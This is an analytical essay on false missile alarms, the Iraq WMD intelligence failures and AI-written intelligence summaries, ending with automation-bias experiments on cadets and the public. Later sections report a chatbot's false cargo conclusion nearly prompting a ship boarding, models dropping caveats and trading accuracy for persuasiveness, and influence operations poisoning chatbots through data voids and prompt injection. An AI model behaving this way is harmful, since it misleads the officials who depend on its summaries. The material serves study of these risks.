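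By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his account is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event.

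The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown about the alarm at the time. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom, a White House military aide, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Not telling Carter was probably sensible, because the duty officers could see that the sensors were blank, and a president woken with news of 1,400 missiles could not have checked anything they had not.

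NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a $16 million test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Test data still entered the system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, before the centre opened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the second error to an operator in Australia who set a switch incorrectly. Staff caught both errors at once because they knew tests were under way.

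### Twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose officers saw no missiles on their own screens. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screen then cleared, before showing 2,020 missiles. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, also records that the Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes before it showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly landed.

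The probable cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, part of the equipment that prepared these messages, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed the false figures. NORAD's officers also could not see what their computers were sending to the other posts.

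Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, and the figures followed no plausible pattern and differed from post to post. In November, the officers' only clue at first had been that the sensors showed no missiles, because the simulated attack was coherent.

The procedure continued after officers stopped believing the alarm. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing was happening. A White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive says that the president's command aircraft taxied into position in Washington. The conference ended 32 minutes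 after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC's crews again started their engines. The president's aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark in the margin.

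SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The computer's output therefore determined that first step in effect, even though a person gave the order. The military changed the rule within weeks. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records that SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. NORAD also got a screen showing its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line test.

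### How close these alarms came to war

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who worked for the National Security Council at the time. In his memoir, William Odom wakes Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 missiles are on their way. Brzezinski is convinced that the United States must retaliate. Odom calls again to say the number is 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski plans to call Carter, Odom calls a third time to report that other warning systems have detected no launches.

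Gates blamed a training tape, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the call to Brzezinski on 9 November 1979. Kimball has since revised his article using newly declassified documents and now dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the figure 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, like the numbers the faulty chip produced. Gates may have combined the two alarms. His story is second-hand whichever date is right, and even in his version Brzezinski waited for confirmation.

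Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, but the GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A false alarm during a missile test was quite possible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines during troop training, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

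An alarm from the warning computers would be much stronger evidence of an attack in a crisis than on an ordinary day. Suppose the computers always show a real attack but also produce three false alarms a year, the upper end of NORAD's own estimate for equipment faults. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about one in 800. If the two countries are close to war and the chance on a given day is 10%, the same alarm raises it to 93%. If the sensors then show nothing, and they would miss a real attack only once in a hundred times, the chance falls to 12%, which is still alarming. Blank sensors would be less reassuring if the attacker might have disabled them first.

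Officers skilled at dismissing false alarms might also dismiss a real one, which would be an error of omission. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause this. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data on 3 June, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. In the autumn of 1979, according to the National Security Archive, Odom had opposed plans to launch missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were not good enough.

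### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. By his account, a siren sounded and the computer reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. He reported it as a false alarm. Kimball quotes him explaining that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

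Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. He told the BBC in 2013 that other operators had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. Ground radars could confirm an attack only once the missiles rose above the horizon, some minutes later. He said it took 23 minutes before he was sure nothing had happened. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

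General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and came to the bunker to investigate, disclosed the false alarm in the early 1990s, so the evidence that it happened does not rest on Petrov's word alone. But the account of what Petrov thought, and why, comes almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. Retellings differ on what he did. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while in the BBC interview Petrov described telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. In 1999 he told *The Washington Post* that his decision had been a gut feeling and that he had put the odds at about even. Admitting this makes him more believable, since a man inventing a heroic story would probably have claimed to be certain.

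It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet commanders would have waited for confirmation from other sources before launching. The Russian government has argued something similar, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. But Soviet leaders were unusually nervous that autumn. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review that concluded the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". If Petrov had endorsed the alarm, his superiors would have had a few minutes to judge it and less reason to doubt it.

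### The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an F-14 fighter.

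The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft by radar and recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and compared the tapes with what the crew had reported.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | Below 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots, increasing |
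| Transponder signal | Mode III, used by civilian and military aircraft | Also Mode II, used only by military aircraft |

The mistake began with the Mode II report. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and the ship's operator had pointed his query at the airport. Fogarty thought the operator had not moved it as the airliner flew on, and so probably picked up a military aircraft still on the ground. Someone announced an F-14, and other crew members began to interpret later information on the assumption that the aircraft was one. Fogarty attributed the reports of a descent to stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

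According to a later explanation, the tracking numbers caused the error. Aegis first gave the airliner one number, then switched to the number that a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was using for it. The old number was then reassigned to a distant American aircraft that was descending. If Rogers asked about the old number, he could have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

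Aegis displayed a code consistent with an airliner, but a military aircraft could send the same code, so the crew had to decide what the plane was. Many retellings wrongly say that Aegis identified the plane as civilian and the crew ignored it. The most useful evidence was the plane's altitude, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show it. Someone had to read it from a small numerical display and notice whether it was rising. Even so, Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

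The navy was investigating itself, and journalists later showed that it had obscured the ship's position inside Iranian waters. Its findings about the tapes are more credible because they embarrassed the crew. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also found that the airliner had been climbing.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer warned him that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and he acknowledged the warning. Another sailor checked a list of scheduled flights and missed Flight 655, which was running late. The ships tried to reach the plane by radio, but made most of their calls on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. They made four on the civilian emergency channel, where the pilots may not have realised that the calls were for them. Rogers took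 the pilots' silence as a sign of hostility. As with the Israeli listening devices, silence was weak evidence unless he knew that someone was listening.

The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had judged the aircraft harmless. It was not on course to attack his ship, it was sending out no radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He did not intervene and later recalled assuming that the better-equipped cruiser knew something he did not.

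### The same check with opposite results

| | Independent second source | Time to check | Did people expect an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Satellites and radars, both blank | False within six to eight minutes | No |
| 3 June 1980 | The same sensors, and NORAD's clear display | Doubted within minutes, closed after 32 | No, though relations were poor |
| 26 September 1983 | Ground radars, but only some minutes later | A few minutes | Soviet leaders feared one, but Petrov thought five missiles implausible |
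| 3 July 1988 | The *Sides*, whose captain's view never reached Rogers | Under four minutes | Yes |

In all four cases no weapon could be fired without a human decision, as current policies on AI in nuclear command also require. Petrov averted the danger by trusting his own judgement over the computer's warning. The *Vincennes* crew also acted on their own judgement when the computer's data contradicted it, and they killed 290 people. They thought they were reporting what Aegis showed and had not decided it was wrong, so their error was not algorithm aversion.

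Where evidence was missing, Petrov and Rogers both relied on what they expected the enemy to do. Petrov thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, which was sensible but could have failed against a small strike on the Soviet leadership. Rogers's expectation of an attack was also reasonable, because he had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and might attack around the Fourth of July, and gunboats were already shooting at his ship. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 relied less on such guesses because they could check the computer's warnings directly against satellite and radar data, and did so before doing anything irreversible.

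SAC and Petrov could also do something useful while they checked. SAC could start its bombers' engines and then shut them down again. Petrov could report a false alarm and correct himself if the radars picked up missiles, though precious minutes would have been lost. Rogers could issue more warnings, but the suspected fighter would come closer each time. Fourteen months earlier, the captain of another American ship in the Gulf, the *Stark*, had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his sailors.

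## The president's daily brief before the Iraq war, and summaries written by AI

The officers who dismissed the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check the computers' output against satellites and radars. A president who reads in the daily brief that a foreign government is hiding weapons has nothing to check the claim against, and depends on the people who wrote the brief.

For American presidents, that page is often part of the President's Daily Brief, a set of short secret articles that the intelligence agencies present every morning. The CIA produced it in 2002, and the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, has been responsible for it since 2005. The staff choose a few subjects from everything the agencies have collected. They tend to pick whatever is most urgent or interested the president last time, so the president influences the selection without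 meaning to.

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after saying publicly that Saddam Hussein had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no revived programme. President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, to find out how the intelligence agencies had erred. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, traces individual claims from the first report to the final speech.

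### More alarming than the estimate

The agencies' fullest statement on Iraq was a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a 90-page joint judgement. The commission found that the estimate's main conclusions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were wrong. It thought the daily briefs were worse, because they made much the same case in more alarmist and less nuanced language.

Some of this came from the format, because a short article has little room to express doubt and a headline has none. But the WMD Commission also found faults that better editing could have prevented. Some titles were more alarming than the text beneath them. Writers dismissed contrary evidence as an Iraqi "cover story" without giving reasons. They used information from a man the agencies had already identified as a fabricator, and credited claims to several sources when nearly everything came from one.

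Repetition made the evidence look stronger still. A president who reads about the same weapons on ten mornings may believe that ten pieces of evidence have arrived, even if they all came from one informant. The commission said the briefs "left an impression of many corroborating reports" (quoted in UPI, 2005).

The brief's readers also added to the repetition. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer often came as another article, which other officials then read. One official's interest in Iraq could therefore produce a stream of articles that persuaded colleagues the subject was important, even if nobody intended this. A search engine has a similar effect when it shows people more of whatever someone else clicked on.

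The commission saw only a limited selection of the briefs and had no authority to examine what officials did with them. Robb doubted that officials relied on the briefs for facts. He told UPI that they read the brief mainly to find out what would drive the president's schedule that day. If he was right, the brief influenced what the government discussed more than what officials believed.

### Curveball's laboratories

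The most alarming claim about biological weapons was that Iraq was making them in laboratories on trucks and railway cars. It came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was talking to Germany's intelligence service, the BND, which would not let the Americans question him. The Germans passed their notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials did not try to check whether he was honest. They considered themselves a "conduit" and thought judging him was the analysts' job.

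The analysts could judge only whether Curveball's story was plausible. They found it detailed and technically sound, and it matched what they already suspected. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used. The analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his reporting was true.

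As the claim moved towards the president, it lost its caveats.

| Date | Document or speech | Claim | Caveat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | A "single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, which the agencies "cannot confirm" | None of these yet |
| October 2001 | Paper by the CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents | That nobody had confirmed any production |
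| July 2002 | Message to senior policymakers | Iraq has mobile facilities, "according to defectors" | That nearly all the reporting came from one defector |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence"; "multiple sensitive sources" describe the laboratories | That the agencies had no direct access to the main source, who was hard to handle |
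| 5 February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations | An "eyewitness" has described the laboratories, and other sources have corroborated him | That CIA officers suspected the eyewitness of lying, and that the agencies had judged another source a fabricator |

The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy. Kennedy similarly misunderstood the phrase "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs.

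Three other sources seemed to support him, but each supplied only one report, so about 97% of the human reporting on the laboratories came from him. His reports together deserved no more weight than a single report, and almost none if he might have made them up. One of the other three sources was the known fabricator, about whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning in May 2002. The agency did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed, and by July they were using his reporting again.

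CIA officers raised doubts before Powell spoke. In the autumn of 2002, a division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign service handling Curveball, who said Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he could not imagine that the case for the laboratories rested on one man. The analysts knew how much rested on Curveball but trusted him, so for months few people saw both that he might be unreliable and that the case depended on him.

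At a meeting on 19 December, an operations officer argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst defended him. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the leading expert on the case. In his summary for the CIA's deputy director, the official wrote that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". He mentioned that the Germans might be downgrading Curveball only in a question-and-answer section near the end.

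The division chief said he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell, who had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his text. Bush had already cited the laboratories in his State of the Union address, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a German officer who supervised the case was aghast when he watched Powell speak.

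The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after its officers finally questioned him and he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had probably lied to gain asylum.

### Did the decision come first?

The commission blamed poor collection and poor analysis. Every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement under political pressure, and it told Bush in a letter that the agencies were "simply wrong". Critics of the war argue instead that Bush had already decided to remove Saddam and that the intelligence served only to justify that decision.

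Their best-known document is a British record of a meeting in Downing Street on 23 July 2002, more than two months before the estimate. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had just returned from Washington and reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Paul Pillar, who was the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence publicly to justify a decision it had already made. He also argued that analysts feel pressure even without orders, because they know which conclusions their superiors will welcome.

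The commission's evidence gives this some support. An Energy Department official denied any political pressure but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not reviving its nuclear programme. After the invasion, CIA managers were slow to disown Curveball, partly because they worried how it would look to their superiors and the White House. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who argued that the agency should admit its mistake lost their jobs. The Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* notes that some people were bound to distrust a commission that the White House had appointed.

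Officials also gave the remaining caveats less weight than they could have. *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, published by The Vindicator, reports that the October estimate expressed "low confidence" about when Saddam would use his weapons, and that Bush and his advisers sometimes overstated what the agencies had told them.

The dates support the commission's account of how the error began, since Curveball's claims reached senior policymakers in the spring of 2000, when Bill Clinton was president and no invasion was planned. But they also support the critics' view of what the claims were for, because Powell spoke six weeks before the invasion, when American troops were already gathering in the Gulf. The claims about laboratories probably did more to win over Congress, foreign governments and the public than to persuade Bush. That still gave the agencies some real authority, since Bush might have found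 it much harder to go to war without a public case, but less than the sequence from brief to speech suggests.

### Iran, 2026: a war without an estimate?

On 18 March 2026, in the third week of the American war with Iran, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. President Donald Trump had claimed that Iranian missiles could soon reach American cities. Gabbard declined to say whether her office had estimated if and when Iran would threaten the American mainland. She told the senators that deciding what counted as an imminent threat was not the agencies' job. Eli Zeira, Israel's intelligence chief in 1973, argued similarly after the Yom Kippur War that judging intentions was the government's job.

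In *How the National Security Council typically functions*, Gregory Treverton took her answer as a sign that the agencies had played no part in the decision. Under President Barack Obama, he had chaired the council that writes National Intelligence Estimates. He added that the Trump administration halved the National Security Council's staff to about 150 in May 2025 and made the director of national intelligence an occasional rather than regular participant in its meetings. When asked on the radio whether his advisers spoke their minds, Trump said they did, and that he then convinced them all to "do it my way".

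Treverton was not in the room and infers what happened from a refusal to answer. Gabbard may have briefed the president fully and preferred not to contradict him in public. But Treverton's account fits other reports from that year. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, Brian O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, suggests that Gabbard's office may no longer be competing to advise the president. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and cancelled security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent.

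If Treverton is right, different wording or sources in the daily brief could not have made much difference. Framing and filtering work on a leader who is undecided or who needs the agencies' public support. But ignoring the agencies is also risky. Treverton thinks the administration misjudged how Iran would respond, which is the sort of question intelligence estimates are meant to answer.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot's conclusion

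According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report further down the chain of command nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring, during the same war. The forces had prepared for the interception.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how a military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot searched classified and public material and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the text into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding parties were getting ready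 when officials looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and called off the operation.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a merchant ship need not lead to fighting. Nobody has said publicly what the cargo was. The sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the armed services had no common rules for catching them.

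Curveball's story stood for four years, whereas somebody checked the ship report against the original material and caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. In both cases, the format had hidden the weakness. Readers of the October estimate could not tell that "multiple sensitive sources" meant mostly one man, nor could a commander reading the ship report know that its central claim came from a chatbot.

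### What the agencies say about AI drafting

American intelligence agencies had been using language models to write summaries for several years by then. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a CIA system used by thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies. It writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said analysts had to be able to tell exactly where the information came from.

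The agencies' ambitions have since grown. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. He described systems that help draft reports, find patterns, test conclusions and point out threats, and said analysts were still experimenting with how to check and cite their output. According to the article, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with very little human involvement. Since October 2026, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also run AI policy for the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton, who is responsible for the daily brief, therefore now has a large say in how the government uses AI.

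Allied services have been more cautious in public. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the prime minister's intelligence assessments, and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute. In its 2024 report, the institute called AI a valuable tool for analysts but warned that it can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence. It recommended more guidance for the people who read AI-assisted assessments.

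The Cipher Brief's article imagines an ambassador who questions an AI system for half an hour before a meeting, instead of reading a morning brief. For decision-makers, the article argues, intelligence would change from a document into "the environment in which they decide." This could reduce the adviser's influence, because an ambassador who can ask "how many people told us this?" depends less on an editor's choice of words. It could also increase that influence, because the software would choose the material for every answer, and nobody else might see the exchange.

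Software could have helped the agencies deal with Curveball, a source who fabricated his claims. In 2005 they had no electronic way to trace a finished report to its sources, so they could not easily find every report that used a fabricator's claims. A program that records those links could count the independent sources behind a claim and flag every document that relies on a withdrawn source. It would need access to information about sources, which agencies guard even from their own analysts.

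### What machine summaries change

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured how faithfully language models keep the limits of a claim. They had ten models summarize abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, then compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about the people in one study into a claim about people in general, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into advice.

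Most of the models made such changes often. Three of them, versions of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and making a model's output less random also helped.

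People made the first two changes themselves in the Curveball case, where "A single source suggests that Iraq has produced" became "Iraq continues to produce". But a brief is often a summary of a summary, so a higher error rate at each step compounds. If a model overgeneralises half the time and the odds for human writers are nearly five times lower, the human rate is about 17%. Over four successive summaries, a caveat would survive 47% of the time with the human writers and 6% with the model, assuming that each step is independent and that nobody checks the original.

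Those figures illustrate the mechanism, but they do not show how a current system would perform on intelligence reports, because the study used scientific abstracts and the companies have since released far more capable models. However, newer models in this study tended to do worse than older ones, so being more capable did not automatically make them more careful with caveats.

A summary can also keep every fact and still change the impression. Abeer Alessa and colleagues tested three families of models in 2025 and found that summaries altered the sentiment of the original in more than a fifth of cases, for example by making a mixed text sound favourable. In about 6% of cases, the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. If an analyst put the evidence first and the doubts last, such a summary could lose the doubts. Some of the 18 remedies the researchers tried worked well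 against particular faults, which suggests that an agency could reduce these distortions if it measured them.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

An AI adviser that answers questions can also argue for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied this through three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement about the issue. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

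The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence. Telling them to do this worked better than telling them to use moral appeals or storytelling, and tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In a briefing with 20 factual claims, that would mean about eight false claims instead of about four. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many specific facts quickly appears to run out of accurate ones.

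Curveball also owed much of his credibility to detail. The analyst who defended him in December 2002 stressed how detailed and technical his reporting was, and the commission thought the size of the October estimate suggested a surplus of evidence. Detail is a reasonable sign of knowledge when it is hard to invent, but a much weaker one when a model can produce 20 specific claims in a few seconds.

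The participants were members of the public with no staff to check anything for them, and the topics were political opinions rather than facts such as the location of a missile brigade. A trained analyst might be harder to sway, but might also have time to check only three of 20 claims.

### Planting sources for the machine to find

Outsiders can influence a summary without altering the software. When someone asks a chatbot about recent events, it typically searches for relevant pages, selects a few and writes an answer from them. A false page on a well-covered subject has to compete with hundreds of good ones, but on an obscure or very new subject there may be almost nothing else to find. Researchers call such a gap a data void. If an outsider fills it with pages that agree with each other, the model may present their content as the accepted view. Companies may also train later models on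 the same pages. A page can also contain hidden commands that a model follows as if its user had written them, a technique known as prompt injection.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a demonstration on Chinese state television. Researchers used a commercial tool to flood the web with reviews of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some still were a day after the hoax became public. Three-month subscriptions to such tools cost about $520 to $4,765.

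Governments are interested too. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions that runs influence campaigns. The documents described "Project 2026", a network of imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. A related Russian operation, Storm-1516, starts with a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video. Blogs and Telegram channels repeat the story until a careless Western outlet publishes it, and by then nothing in it points to Russia. A chatbot that finds the story in five places may present it as well supported.

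How often this succeeds is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. A study in the *Misinformation Review* the same year put the figure at around 5% and warned against exaggerating the Kremlin's reach. It also found that the failures clustered in data voids, where the rate can be much higher than the average. If one question in ten falls in a data void and all the failures happen there, an average of 5% means that half of those questions get an answer that repeats false claims.

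A crisis tends to create data voids, because nobody has yet written about the events of its first hours. Leaders also most want a summary during those hours, when they have the least time to check one. Intelligence agencies are better protected than the public because they have secret sources and employ people to test them. But Osiris works from open material, and the chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo drew on both public and classified data. The Cipher Brief gives no example of a planted page that reached a president.

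Agencies can partly protect themselves by counting independent sources rather than pages. Ten websites run by one Moscow firm are one source, just as a hundred reports from one engineer in Germany were. If a summary stated how many independent sources it had and how old their information was, readers could see when a confident answer had little evidence behind it. But tracing reports to their sources is slow, and the firms that build fake networks try to slow it further.

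## Experiments on officers and officials advised by AI

A misleading summary does harm only if somebody acts on it. Researchers test how readily people do so by giving them AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Only a small part of this research involves soldiers.

### Ten aircraft in nine countries

The test later used at West Point comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn noted that research on AI in international politics, including a 2022 article by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, had concentrated on how crises escalate. They wanted to know when people rely on an algorithm, so they surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

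Each participant learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. The first five timed rounds were easier, with the features only partly covered. In the last five, one feature was completely hidden.

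After participants answered, they usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The text described this adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The experiment randomly varied the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and their first answer was final.

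People changed their answer after advice in 23% of rounds. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those near the average, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

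If the curve is right, an official who has read a few articles about AI and tried a chatbot may be easier to sway than one who has never used it. But the differences are small, and the study did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI. Few participants were near the top of the scale, so the 16% depends on a small group. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right.

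Participants' skill also affected how often they took advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer for an AI 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The exception was advice from a well-trained human analyst, which changed people's answers about 24% of the time regardless of how well they had done in practice. The most skilled participants therefore gave more weight to a person with good credentials than to an AI with the same credentials.

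### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

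| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from a human or an AI | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easy rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

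Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds, in which a participant could see enough of the aircraft to catch a mistake by the AI. Both totals include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about one time in twelve and the public more than one time in six, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

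The cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks. They did much better in practice, so their first answers were probably right more often. Wrong advice would therefore have contradicted them more often, yet they switched to the wrong answer less.

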